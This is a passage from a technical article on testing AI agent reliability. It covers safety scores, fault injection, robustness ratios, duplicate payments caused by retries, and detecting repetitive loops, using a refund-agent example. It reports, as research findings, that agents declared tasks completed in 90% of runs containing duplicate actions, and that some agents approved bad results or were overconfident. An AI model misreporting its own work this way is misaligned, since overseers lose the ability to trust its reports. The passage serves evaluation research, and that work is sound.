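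Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. Otherwise, an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs could make up for it with steady costs. But their safety score is also an average, so it can hide rare disasters too. An agent with eight low-severity violations in 100 runs scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98, and an agent with fewer but more serious violations can get the same score. Testers should therefore report the number of violations at each severity level along with the score.

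Rabanser and colleagues based the severity levels on ratings from GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. It rated each error from 0 to 10. In its instructions, ratings of 6 to 8 were labeled "high", with exposed personal data as an example, but the metric counts those ratings as medium. The researchers acknowledge that using a model as a judge introduces its own reliability problems.

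Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent attempts 26 tasks five times each and none of the 130 runs has a severe violation, the true rate could still be about 2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and possibly higher because the runs repeat the same few tasks.

### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, with one harness for each benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, though some variation remained. They tested robustness in further runs.

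Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some parts improved much more than others:

- Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were low or medium in severity.
- Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, but nearly all agents remained overconfident on τ-bench.
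- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their failures there much better than chance. On GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and some recent models did worse than older ones.
- Outcome consistency remained modest. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because large models know more ways to attempt a task.
- Agents were better at repeating their choice of tools than the order in which they used them. Their costs also varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

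In late November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker can't show whether the pattern holds for later models. The results from Li, Ko and colleagues include Claude Opus 5, whose pass^20 was still 19 points below its average success rate.

The tracker also reports repairs to the GAIA test. Agents had been able to find the answers in a file in their working folder and in copies of the benchmark on the web, and some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of the study.

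The tracker's combined table gives scores for both benchmarks together. These are three of its agents:

| | Least accurate | Most accurate | Most reliable overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Same tools | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Same order | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
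| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Harm severity | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. From the least accurate agent to the most reliable one, accuracy rises by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but reliability starts at 0.69 and can rise by at most 31 points. The most reliable agent achieves 70% of the possible gain in accuracy and 58% of the possible gain in reliability, which is a much smaller difference.

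Predictability accounts for about 14 of the 18 points gained in reliability, and the Brier score can rise with accuracy alone. The separate metrics are therefore stronger evidence than the overall score. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, close to chance, and its outcome consistency was only slightly above that of the least accurate agent.

### Will better agents make these measures unnecessary?

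One could argue that developers should simply make agents more capable and let reliability follow, because a perfect agent would be consistent and could state 100% confidence every time and be right.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it of little practical use, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy, like the two with 75% success in the earlier example, can still differ in whether they fail on known tasks or on unpredictable ones.

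The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 99% average success, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96, so that metric has little room to vary. The harm caused by failures can still vary greatly. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month with 99% success still fails 100 times, and sending payments to strangers is much worse than sending unclear emails.

The level of accuracy an agent needs is a matter of judgment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They note that extending their trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, though they can't yet test this with their data.

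How reliable an agent must be also depends on who acts on the result. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can discard a bad attempt, so an unreliable assistant may still save time. If the refund agent pays customers without review, each failure reaches a customer. The shop could instead have a person approve the refunds the agent prepares, and remove that approval for a type of request only after the agent has had few failures, and no serious ones, over repeated runs.

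## Testing under faults, changed tools and reworded instructions

Repeating the kettle task under identical conditions shows how much the agent varies by itself. In a live shop, conditions also change when the payment system times out, a developer renames a field, or customers ask for the same refund in different words. Testers introduce such changes and measure how far the success rate falls.

### Producing the disturbances

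*Fault injection* means making tools fail deliberately during a test. The tester puts a wrapper, a small piece of software, between the harness and the tools. It passes most calls through and returns a fault for the others. Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of a fault at 0.2 per call and used this mix:

| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests (rate limit) | 20% |
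| Failed connection | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Malformed reply | 3% |
| Empty reply | 2% |

A wrapper can also change a tool's interface without changing what the tool does. In the Princeton version of τ-bench, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the reply is nested inside an extra layer of data. The wrapper translates renamed arguments back before the tool runs, so an agent that reads the new description can still succeed.

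For reworded instructions, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. The kettle request might become "kettle came cracked, order 4417, refund pls".

A rewording can make a task easier or harder by accident. In one published variation, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became a question about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out which city was meant. Testers should read the rewordings before they use them.

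### Comparing disturbed runs with a baseline

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run every task several times without disturbances. The success rate is the baseline.
2. Restore the starting state and run the same tasks with one kind of disturbance.
3. Divide the disturbed success rate by the baseline, and cap the result at 1:

robustness = min(disturbed success rate / baseline success rate, 1).

If the refund agent succeeds in 80 of 100 baseline runs and 72 of 100 runs with faults, its fault robustness is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90.

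The ratio misleads when the baseline is low. An agent that falls from 5 successes in 100 runs to 3 scores only 0.60, although chance could easily explain the difference. Capping the score at 1 also biases the average downward, because tests where the agent happens to do better under disturbance can't offset tests where it happens to do worse. If a disturbance has no effect and the tester makes 100 independent runs in each condition, the average score would be about 0.97 for an agent with an 80% success rate, but only about 0.81 for one with a 5% success rate.

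The ratio can also hide a large change when the baseline is low. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in several benchmarks without changing what they did. On Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, one set of names raised GPT-3.5's score from 2.8 to 9.7 and GPT-4o mini's from 0 to 16.5. The cap would reduce the first ratio to 1, as if nothing had changed, and the second is undefined because its baseline is zero. A tester should therefore report both success rates and the number of runs alongside the ratio.

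Fault tests need repeated fault-free runs as a baseline, because an agent's results can vary even without faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks and checked whether each of six models reached the same final state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% match rate after a timeout is little evidence of damage. Of the four faults in the study, only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

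### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition, rewording and faults in one measure:

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over all tasks, at perturbation level ε and fault level λ.

For a fixed k, plotting R against ε and λ gives a surface, which can show whether an agent that copes with each disturbance alone fails when they occur together. The experiment used these levels:

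| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| ε = 0 | Nothing |
| ε = 0.1 | Synonyms, other date formats, reordered requirements |
| ε = 0.2 | Also irrelevant details, corrections partway through, and paraphrases |
| λ = 0 | Nothing |
| λ = 0.2 | About 17.5% of tool calls have a fault |

The levels of ε are labels for bundles of changes, so a value of 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much disturbance as 0.1. Gupta's formal definition also assigns some changes to other levels, such as paraphrases to 0.3.

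#### Which changes should leave the result the same?

To grade the altered tasks, Gupta uses *metamorphic relations*. These are rules about how the results of different runs should relate to each other, so the tester doesn't have to specify the correct output for every version (*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) gives this definition). Most of Gupta's rules require the same end state, whatever path the agent takes. For the kettle, they might look like this:

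| Change to the request | Required end state |
|---|---|
| "Refund" becomes "money back" | Same |
| The customer adds that the kettle was blue | Same |
| The customer writes 4471, then corrects it to 4417 | Same |
| "Six days ago" becomes the actual date | Same |
| The order's price becomes $45 | Refund of $45 instead of $38 |

The last rule is different because the change affects the facts. Reordering also needs care because it can change the request, as it would if the two parts of "Check that the refund worked, then email me" were swapped.

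#### Models, tasks and results

The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and code checks the final state. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, in two kinds of harness. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. Gupta ran every combination twice, for a total of 480 runs per model.

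Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Their robustness ratios are 0.91 and 0.93, respectively. Each percentage is based on 160 runs, half of them with faults, so the two models differ by only one run at ε = 0.2.

Gupta also tested the types of fault separately, with 80 runs each:

| Fault | Successful runs | Success rate |
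|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta's method is more useful than the figures it produced. The conclusion that rate limits do the most damage is uncertain, because the best and worst results differ by only four runs. Two equally harmful faults would show a gap that large by chance about one time in five. The finding that the simpler harness recovers better is also uncertain, since ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

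### Are the agents robust, or are the tests mild?

In the Princeton study, most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for faults and changed interfaces. Scores for reworded instructions varied much more. It seems odd that an agent can handle a broken connection but fail when a customer uses different words. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

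Faults may also have been much rarer than the probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, an agent that made ten calls would have seen a fault in about 19% of runs. Without the hidden retries, the figure would have been 89%.

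Most of the faults were also easy to notice, since explicit errors make up 90% of the mix. Kraishan found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The wrapper produced these wrong values by, for example, changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models that received it.

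Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded real tool replies and replayed them with 12 types of fault, including out-of-date values. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually used a wrong output confidently instead of crashing.

Larger interface changes can also lower scores. Gu and colleagues gave the actions in a shopping test two sets of new names. AgentLM-14b, which was trained on recorded runs with the original names, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 and 3.1. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46 to 56.4 and 50.5. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found that adding similar-looking tools caused most of the performance loss in a small Qwen model, while renamed arguments and outdated descriptions caused less. The Princeton test changed names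 and formats but added no tools.

The effect of rewording also depends on which words change. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested four small models on simulated science tasks. Rewording the action barely affected their average score of 50.9, but replacing the object's name with a synonym lowered it to 29.9. For the refund agent, calling the product a "water boiler" may therefore be a harder test than asking for "money back" instead of a refund.

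The near-perfect Princeton scores are good evidence that current agents can handle occasional explicit errors and modest format changes, but weak evidence about how they handle plausible but wrong values or a larger set of tools.

### Faults that test nothing

A fault has no effect if the agent never calls the affected tool. In the task with the $140 coffee machine, the agent should not call issue_refund, so a timeout in that tool can't test anything. If the tester counts such runs, the score overstates how well the agent handles the fault. Suppose the fault occurs in 70 of 100 runs and the agent fails half of those, but succeeds in all of the other 30. The overall success rate is 65%, but the rate under the fault is 50%.

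Kraishan chose which tools to alter from each task's reference solution, but removing a tool took effect in only 71% of runs, and renaming arguments in only 74%. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault did not take effect. This corrects the count, but the agent chose the affected tool in all the remaining runs, so they may differ from the excluded ones.

Some faults can't change the result. If find_order lists the kettle as delivered seven days ago instead of six, the customer is still entitled to a refund. Other faults are ones no agent can detect with the tools it has. For example, issue_refund might report success without moving any money, and check_payment_status might repeat the false report.

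*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accepts a fault only if the agent could use its normal tools to find contrary evidence before relying on the false information. It also records when that evidence appears. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false reply and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. In the other 27, the agent may have failed to check, but it did not ignore evidence it already had.

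The tester must also decide whether a retry can work. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, but a retry after "permission denied" always fails. If there is no other way to complete the task, the agent should stop and tell the user, and the grader should accept that.

A tester comparing two agents should give both the same schedule of faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does by sharing random seeds between the systems it compares. An agent may also appear more fragile on long tasks only because it meets more faults there. With a 10% chance of a fault per call, a run with 5 calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and a run with 20 calls has an 88% chance.

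### When a retry pays twice

A timeout tells the agent that no reply arrived in time. It doesn't tell the agent whether the payment system acted. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes several possibilities, which would look like this for the kettle:

| What happened to the first request | What an immediate status check shows | What a second request can cause |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No refund | One refund, as intended |
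| It finished, but the reply got lost | One refund, if the record is up to date | A duplicate, unless the tool refuses it |
| It is still running | No refund | A duplicate when the first request finishes |

The shop's issue_refund tool blocks a second refund for the same order only if the first already appears in the list of refunds. Suppose the first request times out after 30 seconds. The agent checks the list, finds no refund and tries again, and the payment system accepts the second request. After 90 seconds, the first request also goes through, so the customer receives two refunds totaling $76.

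Checking before a retry can't remove this risk unless the agent knows the maximum delay. A check gives the same result whether the first request is still pending or has failed. An agent that always completes the refund after a real failure must eventually retry, so it will also retry a pending request if the delay is long enough. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this for any agent that relies only on checking.

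Li tested nine recent models on simulated business services, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when the reply was lost after the action had finished, but in 56% when the first request was still pending. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a pending request still created a duplicate. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their closing messages would not have revealed the problem. Li's refund tool ignores repeated refunds, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as posts, emails and software deployments.

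An *idempotency key* is an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and act only once. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. A test should therefore check that both requests carry the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a key based partly on the current time period. A retry in the next period would get a new key, so the tester should also check that case.

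Many fault tests can't find duplicates. In ReliabilityBench, a timeout returns an error without running the tool, so a retry is always safe. The Princeton pseudocode works the same way. To test the refund agent for duplicates, the tester should run the kettle task with each of the three kinds of timeout in the table and let all pending payments finish before grading. A grader that only checks whether order 4417 has a refund would pass the $76 run, but the kettle grader would fail it because it compares the whole list of refunds. If the payment system removes reversed refunds from that list, the grader also needs the full payment history, because a customer who received $76 and then had $38 taken back was still affected by the mistake.

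## Finding repetitive loops

A *loop* is a repetition of steps that brings the agent no new information and no progress. An agent has a reason to resend a request that timed out, but agents also repeat calls that have already worked, sometimes until a limit ends the run. Developers use the word "loop" for several problems, and a detector built for one can miss the others.

### Four problems with one name

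| Problem | Example | Where a tester can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | The agent looks up order 4417 twice and gets the same reply | The trajectory |
| State cycle | The agent marks a support ticket as waiting, reopens it, and does both again | The state of the environment after each step |
| Unbounded code | The harness asks the model again after every empty reply, with no maximum | The source code, before any run |
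| Rewording without progress | The agent searches the policy for "cracked kettle", "broken kettle" and "damaged kettle" and learns nothing new | A measure of progress on the task |

In *AgentBench*, GPT-3.5 kept opening and closing cabinet 1 while searching for the soap, which is an example of a state cycle. Code that can loop without limit is a risk, but it may never cause a long run, since the model may give a proper reply on the second try. Even in a harness with sound limits, an agent can repeat itself until it reaches them.

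A model can also get stuck generating the same sentence over and over within a single reply. No tool runs, so a detector that compares tool calls will miss it, but a cap on reply length will end it. Another remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes words the model has already used less likely, but this doesn't seem to help with repeated tool calls. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied such a penalty to an agent and found a repeated call in 66% of runs, compared with 57% without it.

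### Detecting loops in a trajectory

The simplest detector looks for a step that makes an earlier call again and gets the same reply. Chen and colleagues give each step t a signature made of its call aₜ and its observation oₜ:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ).

The function κ puts the call into a standard form, so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments don't matter. The observations must match exactly. Step t is a repeat if its signature equals that of any earlier step in the run, and the *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one repeat. In code, the detector needs only a few lines:

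```python
def repeated_steps(trajectory):
    seen, repeats = set(), []
    for number, step in enumerate(trajectory, start=1):
        arguments = tuple(sorted(step.arguments.items()))
        signature = (step.tool, arguments, step.observation)
        if signature in seen:
            repeats.append(number)
        seen.add(signature)
    return repeats
```

The detector in *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures of how agents progress during a run, compares states of the environment instead:

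1. Record the state at the start and after every action.
2. When a state matches an earlier one, and no state repeats in between, treat the actions between them as a cycle. A single action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one.
3. Compare the cycle with one that ended where it began. If the states and actions are the same, the second cycle is a loop.

The first pass doesn't count, because an agent may return to an earlier state in order to try another path. The *loop ratio* is the share of actions that belong to loops:

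loop ratio = Σ (j − i) / total number of actions,

where the sum covers every loop, and i and j are the positions of the states at which that loop starts and ends.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a stricter rule. Chen and colleagues write that its harness considers the agent stuck only after four consecutive steps with identical calls and identical replies.

#### An eight-step example

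Suppose the customer writes again the next day to ask where the kettle refund is. The payment is still pending. The shop has given the agent a sixth tool, set_ticket, which marks the customer's request as open or waiting. The ticket starts open.

| Step | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order, 4417 | Kettle, $38, refund issued yesterday |
| 2 | check_payment_status, 4417 | Pending |
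| 3 | check_payment_status, 4417, a minute later | Pending |
| 4 | find_order, 4417 | Kettle, $38, refund issued yesterday |
| 5 | set_ticket, waiting | Waiting since 10:04 |
| 6 | set_ticket, open | Open since 10:05 |
| 7 | set_ticket, waiting | Waiting since 10:06 |
| 8 | set_ticket, open | Open since 10:07 |

Step 3 is a legitimate poll, because the payment could have gone through during that minute. Step 4 is a true repeat, and steps 7 and 8 repeat the cycle of steps 5 and 6. A perfect detector would flag steps 4, 7 and 8.

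| Detector | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 4 | 3 | 7, 8 |
| State cycle | 7, 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Four in a row | None | None | 4, 7, 8 |

The exact-repeat detector misses steps 7 and 8 because the times make otherwise identical replies look new. The state detector finds them if the tester defines the state as the ticket and payment statuses, without the times. It misses step 4 because two other calls separate the repeated lookups. The loop ratio is (1 + 2)/8 = 0.375, and a third of that comes from the legitimate poll.

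The four-in-a-row rule raises no false alarm here, but it would raise one if a slow payment returned "pending" four times in a row. It would never catch the ticket cycle, however long it went on, because no two consecutive calls are the same.

If the tester removes times and request numbers before the comparison, the exact-repeat detector can find steps 7 and 8. The tester shouldn't remove everything that looks like a date, though, because a new delivery date may be what the agent was waiting for. For status checks, the detector can allow a set number of polls with a minimum wait between them.

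Some identical replies are informative for other reasons. If a coding agent edits a file, reruns the tests and gets the same error, the repeated error shows that the edit didn't help. The exact-repeat detector would still flag the rerun.

A two-step cycle is a useful test for any implementation of the loop ratio. The pseudocode published with *TIDE* stores only the latest cycle. In the example, step 7 completes an overlapping cycle from "waiting" back to "waiting", which overwrites the one from steps 5 and 6, so the program wouldn't count steps 7 and 8. The formula overcounts long repetitions because it counts overlapping cycles separately, so seven ticket changes in a row would get a ratio of 8/7. A program that checks every cycle against the definition and counts each action at most once avoids both errors.

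#### When only the words change

Rewording without progress is the hardest problem to detect, because useful work often looks the same. Chen and colleagues counted several patterns in runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) with and without each pattern:

| Pattern | Share of tasks | Odds of failure, compared with tasks without it |
|---|---|---|
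| Same call, same observation | 28.6% | 1.62 times |
| Near-duplicate call | 75.7% | 0.68 times |
| Switching to another argument and straight back | 3.3% | 3.10 times |
| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 2.00 times |

A near-duplicate is a call that uses the same tool as another call but with different arguments, where either the change is small or the observation is identical. Three quarters of the tasks had at least one, and those tasks failed less often. A tester who flagged every near-duplicate would mostly flag normal searching. Switching back and forth between arguments is a stronger warning sign, but it is rare.

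Measuring progress directly may work better. After each step, the tester can count how many of the task's requirements the refund agent has met, and read any run in which the count hasn't risen for ten steps.

### Searching source code for loops without a limit

Trajectories show only the loops that happened during testing. Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan to find places in an agent's source code where a loop could continue without limit. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a path that can keep triggering costly actions, or keep adding to stored text, with no effective bound. It works in five stages:

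1. It reads the code and lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, exits, limits and places where stored text grows. Agent frameworks hide many of these behind their own functions, so the program includes descriptions of eight Python frameworks.
2. It builds a graph of which part can lead to which, including links that exist only through a framework, such as one agent handing work to another.
3. It searches the graph for cycles. It keeps those that the running agent can reach and that repeat costly actions or make stored text grow, and it drops harmless ones such as reading a list page by page.
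4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues and whether a limit covers it. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the remaining code excerpts and discards those that turn out to be harmless.

One of the confirmed cases is in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA, whose code calls a model inside an endless loop. If the reply is empty, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again with the longer history. If the model kept returning nothing, the loop would continue and each call would cost more than the last. Limiting the loop to three attempts would fix it.

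Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 open-source agent projects. The first four stages found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, but in a form the program couldn't recognize, such as a framework's default setting. The most common faults were retries without a maximum (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14).

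Precision, the share of reports that were right, is therefore 68/74, or 92%. "Confirmed" here means that nothing in the code would reliably stop the loop, whether or not anyone saw the agent run out of control.

Nobody knows what share of such loops IAL-Scan misses. To look for misses, the researchers gave the same problem to Codex and to GPT-5.5 alone, then checked 239 places that they reported and IAL-Scan did not. They found seven genuine loops. IAL-Scan's 68 confirmed loops and these seven misses don't give a reliable miss rate, because the comparison methods were weak. Codex found only 50 of the 68, and GPT-5.5 alone found 23. The researchers also ran both methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so they didn't search the other 6,285 projects for misses.

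The results also vary between runs. The first four stages always give the same candidates, but in three complete runs the final reports covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. With other language models in the last stage, the reports covered between 41 and 54. A developer who has time to read more false alarms could skip that stage and review all the candidates, about one in five of which was a real fault.

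A scan that finds no loops doesn't rule out later ones. Many agents in the *DeLoop* experiments looped within their limit of 30 turns per task.

### Why agents repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues measured loops mainly on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

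Shortening a long history, as Codex does, can make loops more common. In these experiments, the harness kept the instructions and the six most recent messages, and the model wrote a summary of everything in between. The table gives the share of runs with at least one exact repeat.

| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
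| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 139 tasks that were long enough for the harness to write a summary. Including shorter tasks would mix the effect of summaries with the effect of task length. Llama-3.1-8B looped just as often with the full history as with summaries, so summaries don't affect looping in every model.

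To test whether the missing record is responsible, the researchers took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of each, one with the most recent call and its result and one without them. They then sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

The two versions differed only in the record, which is good evidence that the record caused the effect. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary summaries, because the harness normally keeps the latest call and summarizes only older ones.

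Repeating a call after a summary may also be sensible. If the summary dropped the price of the kettle, the agent has to look up the order again. The detector compares each call with the whole run, so it counts this as a loop even though the price is no longer in the agent's context. With summaries, 57.3% of runs looped. In 32.1% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized, and in 25.2% it repeated at least one call that was still in the context word for word.

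A better record of past actions only partly prevents loops. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, a one-line note of the earlier call and its result prevented nearly as many repeats as the original record. But in complete runs with summaries that kept an explicit list or trace of past actions, between 52% and 63% still looped, so the agent sometimes fails to use information it has.

### Do loops make runs fail?

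Runs with loops fail more often. These are the failure rates from Chen and colleagues, all with summarized histories:

| Model | Runs with a loop | Runs without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

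We can't infer from the 26-point difference how many failures the loops caused, because an agent is more likely to fail a hard task and also takes more steps on it, which gives it more chances to repeat a call. Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions in its looping runs than in its other runs, and only 6.5 of those extra actions were repeats. The chance that a step was a repeat also rose during the run, from 4% in the first five steps to 43% in steps 16 to 20.

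The odds of failure given earlier also support this. Tasks in which the agent repeated a call and got a *new* observation had twice the odds of failure, and this association was stronger than the one for exact repeats. Such calls are often useful, so they are probably a sign of long and difficult runs. The same could be true of many exact repeats.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found repetition in successful runs too. They studied agents that investigate failures in IT systems and labeled the runs with MAST, a published list of agent failure types. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of runs in one group and 59% in the other, but the paper's wording leaves unclear which figure is for successful runs and which is for failed ones. Agents wrongly approved a bad result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so this error distinguished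 the groups much better than repetition did.

In the trajectories that Jha and colleagues studied, most of the repeats were failed tool calls that the agent ran again without correcting them. The researchers found no case in which fetching the same data again led to a useful new analysis. These findings give little support to their suggestion that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. The repeats seem to have been wasteful, but often not enough to make the run fail.

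Comparing loop rates between models is no more reliable as a guide to success, because an agent can fail quickly without repeating anything. In *TIDE*, agents had to cross a grid without falling into holes. Qwen3-4B spent 32% of its actions in loops and still solved 59% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B spent only 5% in loops and solved 12%.

The best evidence on whether loops cause failures comes from removing them. Blocking repeated calls left Qwen3-8B's success rate at 25%, and training the model to avoid repeats barely changed it, though two larger models improved with the same kind of training. Loops probably cause some failures, especially when an agent runs out of steps, but most runs that contain a loop would still fail without it.

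A tester should therefore count loops separately from failures. A loop is a good reason to read a trajectory, and it costs money whether or not the run succeeds. Qwen3-8B's looping runs used about 11,000 more tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than its other runs. A loop can also be a failure itself, as when the refund agent sends the customer the same email six times.

### Choosing a stopping rule

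Ending a run at its first repeat would stop many runs that would otherwise succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 103 of 300 runs with summarized histories, and 54 of those 103 succeeded. Stopping all 103 would have lowered its success rate from 76% to 58%.

Chen and colleagues tried milder rules on Qwen3-8B. Under three of them, the harness intervened only when a detector flagged the agent as stuck.

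| Rule | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| End the run when stuck | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Ask the model to criticize itself when stuck | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |

Each rule was tested only once on the 300 tasks, so differences of two or three points in success rate may be due to chance. None of the rules saved much without ending runs early.

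The first rule is a *duplicate blocker*. When the agent repeats an earlier call, the harness returns the earlier result with a warning and doesn't run the tool. This cut the share of runs that executed a repeated call from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the agent still attempted a repeated call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. The model has to write each blocked call in full, so the blocker reduced tool use but didn't save model time.

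A blocker can also create a loop. If it returns the saved reply to check_payment_status, the refund agent will keep reading "pending" long after the payment has gone through. In Qwen3-8B's unblocked runs, 30% of repeated calls returned a new observation, which a blocker would not have returned. Blocking is therefore safest for data that can't change during the run, such as the policy text.

A cap for each kind of call is more flexible. The program that Jha and colleagues built examines each part of an IT system at most five times, and it must make at least two other examinations before returning to the same part. They did not measure the effect of these limits separately. A similar rule could limit the refund agent to five status checks, with a one-minute wait between them.

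A *step limit* stops every kind of loop, including those no detector recognizes, but it acts late. If successful kettle runs take five to eight calls, a limit of 15 leaves room for recovery and still ends the ticket cycle fairly soon. The developer should base the limit on the lengths of successful runs, because a limit that is too low cuts off slow runs that would have succeeded.

A *budget* limits tokens, money or time. It can end a long loop sooner than a step limit, because the model reads the growing history again at every step. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the model reads

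a × n(n + 1)/2

tokens of it over n steps. With 500 tokens per step, that is 27,500 after 10 steps and 232,500 after 30, so three times the steps cost more than eight times as much. (Some providers charge less for text the model has already read, which reduces the difference.) A time budget is the right protection against a tool that hangs, since a step that never finishes doesn't add to the step count.

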